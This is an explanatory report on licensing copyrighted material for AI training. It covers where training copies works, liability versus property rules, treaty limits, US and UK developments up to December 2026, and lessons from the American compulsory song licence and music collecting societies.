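# Compulsory licences and share-alike rules for AI training data

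## Who may use training data, and on what terms

Generative AI models, which produce text, images, music or computer code on request, learn from very large collections of existing material, most of which belongs to someone. The main body of law at stake is copyright, which gives the author of a work, or the publisher, record label or employer who has taken over the author's rights, an exclusive right. The holder of this right can refuse a use altogether, and so can set its price by bargaining. The right arises as soon as somebody writes, draws or records something, and usually lasts until fifty or seventy years after the author's death. It covers forum posts and holiday photographs as well as novels, but not facts or ideas, so a journalist may report everything another journalist found out, provided the wording is different.

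AI developers have mostly trained first and argued about permission afterwards. Authors, newspapers, record companies and picture agencies have sued them, and governments have had to ask whether there are alternatives to free use and a separate licence from every owner. Record companies and radio stations had also needed more works than they could license one at a time, so lawmakers and owners created compulsory licences and collecting societies for them. Programmers who publish their code openly developed another arrangement, in which users pay nothing but must share what they build. Whether any of these arrangements would suit AI depends first on what training does with a work.

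### Where training makes copies

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces a model from data collection to release, and copying occurs at nearly every stage. A developer first downloads web pages, images, books or ready-made datasets, often billions of items. Each download is a reproduction, the act that copyright most clearly controls. If the material is in a database, a separate European right may also apply, and a website's terms of use may forbid the download even if copyright law allows it.

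The developer then stores the collection, removes duplicates, filters out harmful or low-quality items, and converts the rest into a form that a computer can process. For text this means tokenisation, which cuts sentences into short pieces and gives each piece a number. In the department's example, a line from a Sherlock Holmes story, "Sher" becomes 17375 and "lock" becomes 908. Anyone with the table matching pieces to numbers can turn the sequence back into the story, so the tokenised file is still a copy. If the developer passes the dataset to others, the right to distribute copies or make them available online also applies.

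In training, the next step, the program predicts the hidden next word in a passage and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) according to the error. The computer must hold the passage in memory while it does this, which creates another, brief copy. UK law allows some temporary copies, but only transient or incidental ones with no economic significance of their own. A dataset that stays on a developer's disks for months fits that description poorly. Fine-tuning, which is later training on smaller, specialised collections, repeats the whole sequence.

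A finished model contains parameters, not text files, but it can reproduce some passages almost word for word, particularly those that occurred many times in the training data. Researchers call this memorisation. If memorisation means that the model contains the work, distributing the model may itself amount to distributing copies, and courts have disagreed on that point. An output that repeats a protected passage is a separate reproduction. Many AI assistants also look up documents while answering a question, which copies works without any training. A licence for "training" alone would not cover these lookups or outputs that repeat protected passages.

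A work often has several owners, and permission from one does not cover the others' rights. In the department's example of a pop song, different people may own the composition and the lyrics, the producer has rights in the recording, and the performers have rights in their performance.

### From free use to refusal

Lawmakers can set different terms for the same act of copying. The table orders the rules by how much control they give owners, from least to most.

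| Rule | Can an owner refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | No | Nobody: the price is zero |
| Exception with opt-out | Yes, by declaring it | Nobody, for works left in; owner and developer, for works taken out |
| Compulsory licence | No | The state, through a statute, tribunal or ministry |
| Extended collective licence | Usually, by opting out | A collecting society and the users, for members and non-members alike |
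| Voluntary collective licence | Yes, by not joining | A collecting society and the users, for members only |
| Exclusive right | Yes | Each owner, by bargaining |

A collecting society licenses many owners' works together, collects the money and pays it out. A levy is a charge on a product or on revenue that goes into a fund for creators. As with a compulsory licence, owners cannot refuse it, but the payment need not depend on whether any particular work is used. India's proposed licence for AI training is fully compulsory, meaning that owners would be paid and could not refuse.

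Share-alike belongs at the bottom of the table because the owner keeps the exclusive right, which may be surprising for an arrangement associated with free culture. The owner uses that right to let anyone copy and adapt the work without payment, provided they release any adapted version under the same open terms. Nobody has to negotiate, because the terms are standard and public. But the terms bind only people who need permission. Where the law lets developers train freely, they can use the work without accepting the licence, so a broad exception for AI weakens share-alike licences as much as paid ones.

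### Property rules and liability rules

Economists and lawyers usually discuss this range in terms that *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) introduced for law in general. Under a property rule, such as an exclusive right, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, such as a compulsory licence, someone may take the thing without consent by paying a value that an outside body has fixed, even if the owner would have asked for more. The third category, inalienability, forbids the sale altogether.

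Calabresi and Melamed use the example of Guidacres, a tract of land with 1,000 owners who each hold one parcel, to explain why a legal system might allow compulsory purchase at a fixed price. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and a neighbouring town would pay up to $10 million to turn the land into a park. Both sides could gain from a sale, but it may fail because each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them do, their total demand exceeds $10 million. Compulsory purchase at a fixed price removes this problem. Even where bargaining would eventually succeed, it is wasteful if an official valuation would cost less.

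Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them. They are a bigger obstacle to trade in training data than in land because each item of data is worth so little. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants ten million articles, each of which would add $5 to the finished model's earnings, and each author would accept $2. Every sale is worth making. But if tracing one author, agreeing terms and sending the money costs $40, transaction costs for the collection would total $400 million. The articles are worth only $50 million to the developer, so no sale happens. If a statute set the price at $3, and a central office handled each payment for 50 cents at the developer's expense, the developer would gain $1.50 per article and the author $1, for a combined gain of $25 million.

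The same arithmetic shows the problem with liability rules. Suppose one author in a hundred stands to lose $20 because readers will ask the model instead of visiting the author's site. A property rule would let that author stay out, but the statute pays $3 and leaves the author $17 worse off. The scheme as a whole still produces a net gain of about $23 million, although 100,000 authors lose money. If such cases made up more than about 14 per cent of the collection, the scheme would produce a net loss. Calabresi and Melamed recognised this problem in the case of land. An official cannot tell an owner who is bluffing from one who really values the land at more than the neighbours do, and so pays an "objective" price that may be too low.

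Unlike the town in the Guidacres example, which needs every parcel, a developer can usually do without any given article, so a single holdout has little power, except among co-owners of one song. The stronger argument for a liability rule here is the cost of dealing with so many people, which depends on how ownership is spread. A newspaper group with two million articles can sell access in one contract, and if the lawyers cost $100,000, that is five cents an article. This fits the deals developers have signed, which have tended to be with large publishers, according to *AI and copyright* (2026), a summary of a House of Lords committee report by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The case for compulsion is strongest for scattered individual authors and weakest for large publishers' catalogues.

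Legal economists have since argued over how far the scheme holds. *Optional Law in Property* recounts that many later articles claim some liability rules work better than property rules even when transaction costs are low, while property scholars reply that those articles' examples are not really about property and that a right to refuse should remain the default. Efficiency is not the only consideration. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when the state sets the price, it can also use it to redistribute wealth, and much of the political argument over AI licensing is about who should gain.

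### What the treaties allow

The Berne Convention, the copyright treaty of 1886, limits which options in the table its more than 180 member states can choose. Three parts of it are relevant here.

Article 5 of the Berne Convention bans formalities, so a state may not make the enjoyment or exercise of a foreign author's rights depend on registration, a notice or any similar step. As a result, no complete register of works and owners exists, which is a large part of why finding them is so expensive. Critics say that an opt-out rule is also a formality if it protects only owners who put up a machine-readable notice. Defenders reply that the copyright exists without the notice, and that the opt-out only sets the limit of an exception. That is a plausible reading of the text, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the ban, since an author who has never heard of the notice still loses control.

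Exceptions must pass the three-step test in Article 9 of the Berne Convention. A state may permit copying without consent only (1) in certain special cases, (2) where the copying does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and (3) where it does not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property repeats the test, and one state can enforce it by bringing a complaint against another. In 2000 a WTO panel found that an American exemption for music played in shops, bars and restaurants failed the test, partly because it covered too many of the country's restaurants and bars, a majority of them, to count as a special case. An exemption for all commercial AI training would meet the same objection.

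Payment helps satisfy the third step of the test. The committee report of the 1967 conference that drafted the test says that photocopying on some scale inside companies might not unreasonably prejudice authors if national law secured them fair remuneration. Payment doesn't help with the second step, which may be getting harder to satisfy. If publishers now regularly sell training licences, training looks more like a normal way of exploiting a work.

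Finally, the Convention lists a few uses for which states may replace the exclusive right with a right to payment. The main ones are broadcasting and related ways of transmitting works to the public, and the recording of music whose author has already authorised one recording. An appendix adds licences for translation and reprinting in developing countries. AI training is not on the list, so a compulsory licence for it has to pass the three-step test. Supporters of such a licence argue that if a state may allow a use for free, it may also allow it for a fee. That reasoning is sound, but it applies only if the free exception would itself be lawful.

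### The law in December 2026

In the United States, whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission depends on fair use, a flexible defence in which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. If training is fair use, developers owe nothing and do not need a compulsory licence. Two federal trial judges in California ruled on the issue in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the developer, on narrower grounds. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the second ruling as holding that such training is usually not fair, and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued the case poorly.

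The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. ROSS, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. ROSS could have written its own training questions from the roughly ten million copyright-free court opinions it had, but it took the headnotes because that was quicker. The court rejected that reason, writing that "ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

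The ruling's reach is uncertain. ROSS's program generated no new text, a point the court gave some emphasis, and Third Circuit decisions do not bind the New York and California courts hearing most of the large cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges also misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can hardly be worded any other way. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that a California judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence at an October hearing on song lyrics. On 5 November, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

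One dispute in these cases is whether lost licence fees count as harm when a court assesses fair use. In a brief supporting the authors and publishers who are suing OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues that robust markets for training licences already exist and that unpaid copying harms those markets. Developers call this circular, because owners can sell such licences only if the law requires them, and both California judges refused to count the lost fees. But the New York appeals court held in 1994 that photocopying journal articles was less excusable once a clearing house could sell permission cheaply. On that reasoning, a working collective licence would make fair use harder to claim, so developers who expect to win on fair use have a reason not to help build one.

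Alsup's split ruling left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, facing a trial over its pirated library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Silicon Canals, citing the court's order, reports that the settlement covers 482,460 works and that owners had claimed 440,490 of them by April. Owners receive about $3,000 per work before costs, a rate at which ten million works would cost $30 billion. The payment settles piracy claims, so it is not a market price for training on a book. US law allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work in an ordinary case and up to $150,000 in a wilful one, and Anthropic paid to avoid a trial with those damages at stake. The settlement gives it no licence for future training, and the ruling that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use still stands, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion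 AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner opts out by reserving the right in an appropriate way, which for online material includes a machine-readable notice. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mining for scientific research have a broader exception that owners cannot opt out of. Owners who do not opt out receive no payment, while those who do are back under a property rule, with its transaction costs. A notice on the website where a photograph appears also does not protect copies of it elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties apply to any such model sold in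 the EU, wherever it was trained.

Britain's existing copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception, with an opt-out for rights holders, as its preferred reform. Most of the 11,520 responses came from the creative sector, many were based on template letters, and most rejected the plan. Some AI developers also disliked it because they considered it stricter than the rules in rival countries. In its March 2026 report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology dropped its preference for this option without adopting another. It proposed to gather more evidence and not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

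Earlier that month, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had urged a firmer, "licensing-first" approach. As Mishcon de Reya summarises it, this would rule out the opt-out exception, require developers to disclose their training data in detail, and give collecting societies a key role in opening the licensing market to smaller copyright owners. The committee blamed the government's delay for holding that market back. The department was cautious mainly because it had little evidence, including on whether a change in British law would affect training at all, since developers can be expected to train wherever the rules are most permissive. A compulsory licence has the same problem as an exception, because developers can avoid the duty to pay by copying the works abroad unless that duty attaches to selling the model in Britain.

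## The American compulsory licence for songs

The United States has had a compulsory licence for songs since 1909, so its effects are unusually well documented. It began with the player piano, which plays music from a roll of perforated paper. Manufacturers were selling rolls of popular songs without paying anyone, and a publisher, White-Smith, sued the Apollo Company over two of the publisher's songs. The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in 1908, holding that a copy had to be something a person could read, which a piano roll was not. Judges deciding whether a model's parameters contain a copy of a book face a similar question, although Congress has since widened the definition to include copies that people can perceive only with a machine's help.

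Congress was already revising the copyright statute and wanted to give composers control over mechanical copies. But the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, had signed long exclusive contracts with dozens of publishers, hoping Congress would create this right. An exclusive right would have given Aeolian control over mechanical copies of much of the country's popular music. The 1909 Act therefore let composers decide whether anyone could make mechanical copies of a song, but once they had allowed one manufacturer to do so, any other could make its own for two cents a copy. The industry still calls this payment a mechanical royalty.

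The compulsory licence was originally meant to stop one buyer from cornering the supply of songs. Transaction costs, the main argument for a compulsory licence in AI training, were only a minor reason for it. However, a rich AI developer could repeat Aeolian's strategy by buying exclusive training rights to most of the good material in a field.

### What inflation did to two cents

Congress wrote the two-cent rate into the statute and did not change it for 69 years. In 1978 the rate rose to 2.75 cents, but consumer prices had risen about sevenfold, so keeping up with inflation would have required roughly 14 cents. In practice the statutory rate was a ceiling, because a record company that could always use the compulsory licence had no reason to pay more. It could still bargain for less, and many recording contracts have paid singers who write their own songs only three quarters of the statutory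 rate.

Officials later took over setting the rate, but the rate for records and downloads still stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 through 2022, while prices overall rose by about half. Some of the publishers and record companies that agreed to keep it there belonged to the same corporate groups. The officials can reject a settlement if a participant objects and the terms seem unreasonable, as the Copyright Royalty Board explains in a rule on webcasting. They did so in 2022 after songwriters protested, and the parties then proposed 12 cents, adjusted yearly for inflation. PRIA's *Records Get Pricier* gives the 2026 rate as 13.1 cents, and Newsroom America reports 13.6 cents for 2027. The original two cents would be worth about 70 cents today.

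Indexing the fee from the start would have prevented most of this, and an AI licence with a fixed fee per work could easily include an indexing clause. Streaming services pay a percentage of revenue, which adjusts by itself but gives the licensee a reason to report less revenue.

### How section 115 works now

The licence is now in section 115 of the Copyright Act. It applies only to compositions, and only after a recording has reached the American public with the owner's permission. Anyone may then make and sell their own recording and adapt the arrangement to the performer's style, as long as they keep the basic melody. The licence doesn't allow them to use somebody else's recording, put the song in a film or print the lyrics.

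Until 2018 a streaming service needed a separate licence for each song and often could not find out who owned it. The streaming companies' trade association, DIMA, blames the publishers, who controlled the ownership data and for decades referred licensees to an agency that their trade body owned. Services held on to money they could not assign to an owner, and publishers sued them. One publisher, Wixen, claimed $1.6 billion from Spotify.

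The Music Modernization Act of 2018 introduced a blanket licence for streaming and downloads. A service files one notice, reports its usage every month and makes one payment for all the songs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Designation of Music Licensing Collective and Digital Licensee Coordinator* (2019) lists the duties of the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), the non-profit body that runs the system. The MLC has to identify the song in each recording, keep a database of owners and handle their claims. A service that does not pay can lose the licence. The MLC terminated Napster's licence for missed royalty payments, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

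The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the rates every five years. Since the 2018 Act, the judges have had to aim for the rates that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. These are hard to estimate because everyone can license the songs at the official price, so there is no free market to observe. The two sides often settle, and the Copyright Royalty Board (2022) adopted a settlement as the basis of the streaming rates for 2023 to 2027.

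When the parties do not settle, setting the rates can take longer than the period they cover. The judges finalised the rates for 2018 to 2022 only in August 2023, after an appeal. Billboard's *Songwriters & Publishers Due Nearly $400M After Final Streaming Royalty Rate Determination* reports that services had underpaid by $419.2 million for 2021 and 2022. The MLC was still processing the corrections in 2025. The next round, for 2028 to 2032, is under way, and Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) reports that five services have filed their proposals. AI developers release new models every few months, so a five-year rate would have to suit products that did not exist when the judges set it.

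### From a subscription to one song

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Royalty rates and calculations* sets out the streaming formula in four steps. Suppose a service has one million subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and it pays record companies $5.5 million a month for the recordings.

1. The starting figure for 2026 is 15.3 per cent of revenue, or $1.53 million. The service must compare this with an alternative figure based on its payments to record companies and use the larger one. For an ordinary subscription the alternative is 26.2 per cent of those payments ($1.441 million) or $1.10 per subscriber ($1.1 million), whichever is smaller. So the service uses $1.53 million.
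2. It subtracts what it pays performance-rights societies, which license the same songs for public performance. If that is $600,000, $930,000 remains.
3. It checks the result against a minimum of 60 cents per subscriber, here $600,000. The pool stays at $930,000.
4. The MLC divides the pool by the number of plays. With 500 million plays, each one earns 0.186 cents, and a song with 100,000 plays earns $186 for the month. Its writers and their publishers share that sum.

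Each play of a song longer than five minutes counts as at least 1.2 plays. Direct deals can replace the official terms, but they covered only about 3 per cent of the royalties that services reported for 2025.

The alternative figure in step 1 protects songwriters if a service reports low revenue. Record companies negotiate their own share, and the songwriters' minimum rises with that share. The dispute with Spotify depends on how well this protection works for bundles.

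### Spotify's audiobooks

Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its American Premium subscription in November 2023 without changing the price of $10.99 (Fortune, 2024). From March 2024 it reported Premium as a bundle, so part of each subscription counted as payment for audiobooks. The table applies the bundle rules to the example above, assuming that the service assigns 40 per cent of its revenue to audiobooks and that all subscribers are active.

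| | Music only | Music and audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted for music | $10,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| 15.3% of that revenue | $1,530,000 | $918,000 |
| Alternative figure from record company payments | $1,100,000 | $1,347,500 |
| Larger of the two | $1,530,000 | $1,347,500 |
| Pool after $600,000 in performance royalties | $930,000 | $747,500 |
| Payment for 100,000 plays | $186.00 | $149.50 |

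The song earns about 20 per cent less, although listeners pay the same and play it as often. The pool would have fallen by almost two thirds without the alternative figure, which for bundles is 24.5 per cent of payments to record companies, with no limit per subscriber. RouteNote's *Spotify wins MLC bundling lawsuit* cites insiders' estimates that the change could cost songwriters and publishers as much as $150 million.

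The MLC sued Spotify in May 2024 and lost the initial ruling in January 2025. The regulations define a bundle as music together with another product of "more than token value", and Judge Analisa Torres found that audiobooks clearly qualified. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins audiobook bundling lawsuit as court dismisses legal action* points out that the publishers had themselves agreed to the lower bundle rate in the 2022 settlement. Universal, which owns one of the largest song catalogues, had announced a direct deal with Spotify days before the ruling, but smaller owners lacked its bargaining power.

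The case continues on narrower grounds. In an amended complaint, the MLC argues that Spotify miscalculated the bundle royalties, partly by overvaluing the audiobooks. On 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal the January 2025 ruling before the rest of the case ends, but also struck out Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling*. In the example above, a lower audiobook value would help songwriters only if it fell below about 12 per cent of the price, because above that the alternative figure determines the payment.

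An AI licence based on revenue would have this problem more often. Developers sell models together with office software, search and cloud storage, and some models earn nothing directly. The music formula also uses the record companies' freely negotiated payments as a second measure of what the material is worth, and there may be no equivalent for AI.

### Unmatched royalties

A compulsory licence lets a service use a song, but someone still has to find the owner to pay them. Since 2007, services had accumulated royalties that had not been matched to owners, and the 2018 Act limited their liability for past use if they handed this money to the MLC. Billboard's *The MLC Receives Over $424M in Unmatched 'Black Box' Streaming Royalties* put the total in February 2021 at $424.4 million. Later corrections to the rates reduced it to $397.3 million. By June 2026, the MLC had paid out $236.6 million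 of that, or 59.6 per cent.

These were the hard cases, which the services had already failed to solve. The MLC (2025) told the Copyright Office in a letter that by November 2025 it had matched 79 per cent of the money to songs but paid out only 57.5 per cent. The gap was about $88 million, mostly money it could not release because nobody had claimed a share of the song or because claims conflicted.

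The MLC has matched a larger share of newer royalties. For streams in 2021, it at first matched 83.1 per cent of the money and paid out 73 per cent. By March 2026 those figures had risen to 93.9 and 87.9 per cent. Both are shares of money, so they are a poor guide to how many obscure songs remain unidentified.

The MLC's initial match rate was 84.9 per cent for 2022 and 84.5 per cent for 2025, although the MLC says that the rate has steadily increased and its database grew by eight million songs in 2025 alone. Match rates rise later, when the MLC rechecks old reports as owners register. A critic on The Trichordist, a blog for musicians, objects that a match rate of 80 to 85 per cent sounds impressive but leaves about $20 million a month unmatched. That is close to the total still unpaid after a normal month, but only part of that total is unmatched. The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution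 Recap* (2026) lists $12.9 million without an identified song, $5.2 million in unclaimed shares and $1.1 million in dispute, out of $77.1 million.

Money that stays unclaimed eventually goes to the owners the MLC has identified, in proportion to their market share, so the largest publishers receive the most. Publishers also hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board, which gives the people overseeing the search for missing owners a financial interest in its failure. Publishers must pass at least half of each payment to their own songwriters, who did not write the songs that earned the unclaimed money.

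The MLC plans the first of these payouts for 2027. *ARTISTS* (Houghton, 2026) gives the amount as $424 million, but that appears to be the old 2021 total. The MLC's accounts show $81.9 million still pending from streams in 2021, the first year under the blanket licence.

The system costs little to run compared with the royalties it handles. The services fund it on top of the royalties, and in 2025 they paid $40.2 million, or 4.26 per cent of the royalties they reported. That is about 76 cents for each of the 52.6 million songs in the database, against average royalties of about $18 per song. These figures exclude what owners spend on registering their songs and checking the data. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation* reports that the Copyright Office renewed the MLC's appointment in 2026 and called the blanket licence "a great success", but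 asked the MLC to disclose more about its match rates and investments.

### Recordings, with and without a compulsory licence

The rules for streaming a recording, rather than the song on it, depend on how much control the listener has over what plays. If a service works like radio, section 114 of the Copyright Act gives it a compulsory licence. Such a service may not, for example, play more than three songs from one album within three hours, so that listeners cannot use it instead of buying the album. The Copyright Royalty Board sets the price, which for 2021 was 0.21 cents per play on a free webcasting service. Satellite radio pays 15.5 per cent of its gross revenue, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Royalty fees for the public performance of sound recordings*.

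A collecting society called SoundExchange receives the money and gives half to the recording's owner, 45 per cent to the featured artists and 5 per cent to session musicians and singers. Record companies cannot keep the artists' share to recover an advance, because they never receive it. An AI licence could also pay creators directly, which would matter to authors and journalists who have signed away their copyright.

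When listeners pick the songs themselves, no compulsory licence covers the recording. Record companies can refuse, and they bargain for a share of revenue, usually more than half. Songwriters and publishers, under their compulsory licence, get about 15 per cent of revenue from the same streams. Some of the difference may come from songwriters and publishers losing the right to refuse, but record companies also pay for recording and promotion, and three of them control so much popular music that a service can hardly open without them.

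Film and television are a fairer comparison, because there the owner of the song and the owner of the recording can both refuse. A producer who wants a well-known recording on a soundtrack customarily pays both owners the same amount. This suggests that the compulsory licence does lower the price of songs, although a film needs one particular song and a streaming service needs nearly all of them.

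Congress distinguished the two kinds of streaming by whether the service was likely to replace sales. On that reasoning, a compulsory licence would be easiest to justify for models that do not compete with their training material, such as one that sorts recordings by genre. A program that generates songs for people to listen to instead of existing ones is closer to on-demand streaming, where owners kept the right to refuse a licence.

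### What would carry over to AI training

The best argument from section 115 is that the blanket licence spares services from negotiating for 50 million songs, many with several owners, which none of them could do. It also gives newcomers the same rates as Spotify, and the smallest services pay only $2,500 a year towards the MLC's costs. A small AI developer has no comparable way to obtain the catalogues that a rich competitor can license directly. An AI licence could also keep the rule that a song must already have been released, which would exclude unpublished manuscripts and private messages.

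Songs are unusually well documented. They have titles, credited writers and a publishing business that has kept ownership records for over a century, yet the MLC still fails to match about 15 per cent of the money to its owners at the first attempt. Most web pages and forum posts have no such records, so a body running a compulsory licence for them would probably collect money much faster than it could find anyone to pay.

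The bigger difference is that training has no plays to count. A service counts how often people listen to each song, and the formula turns those counts into payments. A developer can record which works it copied, but each of the millions of works changes the parameters only slightly, and the finished model contains no record of which ones it draws on. If the $930,000 from the example were split equally among ten million works, a limerick and a medical textbook would each earn 9.3 cents. Paying by the word would favour the textbook, but it would also reward anyone who filled a website with machine-written text. Researchers can estimate how much a training item influenced an output, but their methods require a lot of computation on large models and are too imprecise to settle a royalty dispute.

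Even play counts are open to fraud. The MLC's letter discusses a federal prosecution in which a musician allegedly used AI to help inflate streaming royalties. The people involved demanded payment while the MLC was withholding it. The MLC could withhold it because implausible listening patterns reveal such schemes. A payment merely for being in a dataset would be easier to obtain and harder to investigate.

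Enforcement would differ as well. If a streaming service stops paying, it loses its licence, and every further stream infringes copyright. A developer that stops paying has already made its copies and still has the model. This is another reason, besides the possibility of training abroad, to tie the payment duty to selling the model.

### The Copyright Office's view in 2025

The US Copyright Office considered compulsory licensing for AI in the third part of its study of copyright and AI, released in a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025. Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* notes that the administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, less than 24 hours later. Her dismissal left the report's standing unclear. By May 2026 Perlmutter was again signing decisions as Register of Copyrights, including the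 renewal of the MLC's appointment.

The US Copyright Office advised against a compulsory licence for AI training for now. It argued that Congress should consider one only where a market has clearly failed, because such a licence takes away an owner's right to refuse, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*. The Office acknowledged that licensing everything a large model needs would be very difficult, but it saw voluntary deals emerging for music, news and images and wanted to give them time. It also warned that a compulsory licence is hard to remove once industries have built themselves around it, and that an early one could discourage better arrangements. Where voluntary licensing proves unworkable, it suggested considering extended collective licences, according to AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training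 Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025).

The history of section 115 supports the warning. In 2005 Marybeth Peters, then head of the Office, proposed repealing the licence and letting collecting societies negotiate instead. Congress did not act on the proposal, and in 2018 it expanded the licence. Most people who commented on compulsory licensing during the Office's study also opposed it or had doubts. Rights holders said the market had not failed and that they wanted to keep the power to refuse a licence. Developers argued that training was fair use and that the sum owed for any one work would be tiny in any case.

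Supporters of a compulsory licence reply that the deals the Office pointed to mostly involve large catalogues, and that waiting will not make scattered individual owners cheaper to find. They can also argue that, if courts decide training is fair use, a compulsory licence would take nothing from owners and would give them a payment they would not otherwise get. If courts decide training is not fair use, the Office's objection applies in full, and owners would be giving up a valuable right for a price set by statute. The statutory price for songs once stayed the same for 69 years.

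## Blanket licences from music collecting societies

The voluntary deals that the US Copyright Office prefers to a compulsory licence have a long precedent in music. Section 115 covers copies of songs, but American songwriters have an exclusive right over most public performances, such as those on the radio or in a bar. It was impractical for bars to negotiate with every songwriter and for songwriters to check every bar, so in 1914 a group of composers and publishers founded ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, to license their performance rights together.

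ASCAP could sell few licences until music users believed they needed its permission. Restaurants argued that they owed nothing because diners paid for the food, not the music. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1917, in a case brought by ASCAP co-founder Victor Herbert. ASCAP paid its first royalties in 1921.

### How a society prices and divides

Members authorise a collecting society to license their songs, and the society sells blanket licences to its whole repertoire. Radio and television stations usually pay a percentage of revenue, while bars and shops pay a flat fee that depends on things like their size. The fee does not rise with each song played, so it gives a station no reason to play less music.

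Dividing the money is easy when the user keeps a log. Suppose a station pays $1 million a year and the society keeps 10 per cent for its costs, roughly what ASCAP keeps. If the log lists 300,000 plays, each play earns $3, which the songwriter and publisher usually split equally.

Where nobody keeps a complete log, societies use samples. If a society listens to 5 per cent of a station's hours, it counts each play it hears as 20. This is right on average, but a song played ten times a year has about a 60 per cent chance of earning nothing, and is overpaid if the society hears it. For bars, societies often have no sample either, so they divide the fees according to what radio stations played. Songwriters have accepted such estimates for a century, and an AI licence would need them too.

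### Why joint pricing needed supervision

A society that licenses nearly every popular song at one price is also a cartel. When ASCAP demanded much higher fees from radio stations, the broadcasters founded a rival society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939, and for most of 1941 the main networks played no ASCAP songs. The Justice Department sued both societies under antitrust law. Both settled in 1941 by accepting consent decrees (court orders agreed between the parties), which still bind them in amended form.

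Under the decrees, members can still license their songs directly. The societies must license anyone who applies and treat similar users alike. If a society and an applicant cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets it in what the industry calls a rate court, and the applicant may play the music while the case continues. ASCAP has had a rate court since 1950 and BMI since 1994.

The television network CBS nevertheless argued that the blanket licence was illegal price-fixing, and asked to pay only for the songs it used. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat the licence as automatically illegal. Competitors had agreed on a price, but the Court saw the blanket licence as a different product from the individual songs, and one that no single songwriter could sell. It gave immediate access to millions of songs, including ones a producer had not planned to use,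 and protection from lawsuits by their owners. The Court also noted that CBS could still approach songwriters directly. A lower court then weighed the licence's benefits against its harm to competition and upheld it, because CBS had not shown that direct licensing was impractical.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that a network with a blanket licence paid the same whether it used one song or thousands. It therefore saved nothing by finding a cheaper song elsewhere, and songwriters had little reason to compete on price.

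The Court's reasoning would also support a pool of training rights, since AI developers too want quick access to a large repertoire and protection from lawsuits. It would support the pool less strongly if members had promised not to license their works individually. ASCAP could not run a pool of training rights, because its decree limits it to performance rights and training involves copying.

### Merges's argument for exclusive rights

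The law professor Robert Merges used ASCAP to argue against compulsory licences in *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996). He reasoned that if owners can refuse permission, users who need many works have to deal with them, and both sides soon find separate negotiations too expensive. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, they have a reason to build an institution that sets standard prices. Owners give up the right to refuse each use, as they would under a compulsory licence, but they do so by contract. People who know the industry set the terms and can revise them. A compulsory licence removes the pressure to build such an institution, and its terms are hard to change because every revision requires lobbying the legislature.

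The royalty for mechanical copies was frozen for a long time while ASCAP's fees were not, which supports Merges's argument. But ASCAP's licence is less private than Merges suggests, because a user can insist on getting one and a judge can set the fee. For users it works much like a compulsory licence, although songwriters can still leave ASCAP.

Judges are not obviously better than Congress at setting prices. In 2014 one New York judge set the internet radio service Pandora's fee to ASCAP at 1.85 per cent of revenue, and in 2015 another set its fee to BMI, which had a roughly comparable repertoire, at 2.5 per cent. The decrees have also been hard to change. Large publishers tried to withdraw their songs from internet services only, hoping to negotiate higher fees directly, but in 2013 the judges ruled that they must either keep their songs in the pool for all users or withdraw them entirely.

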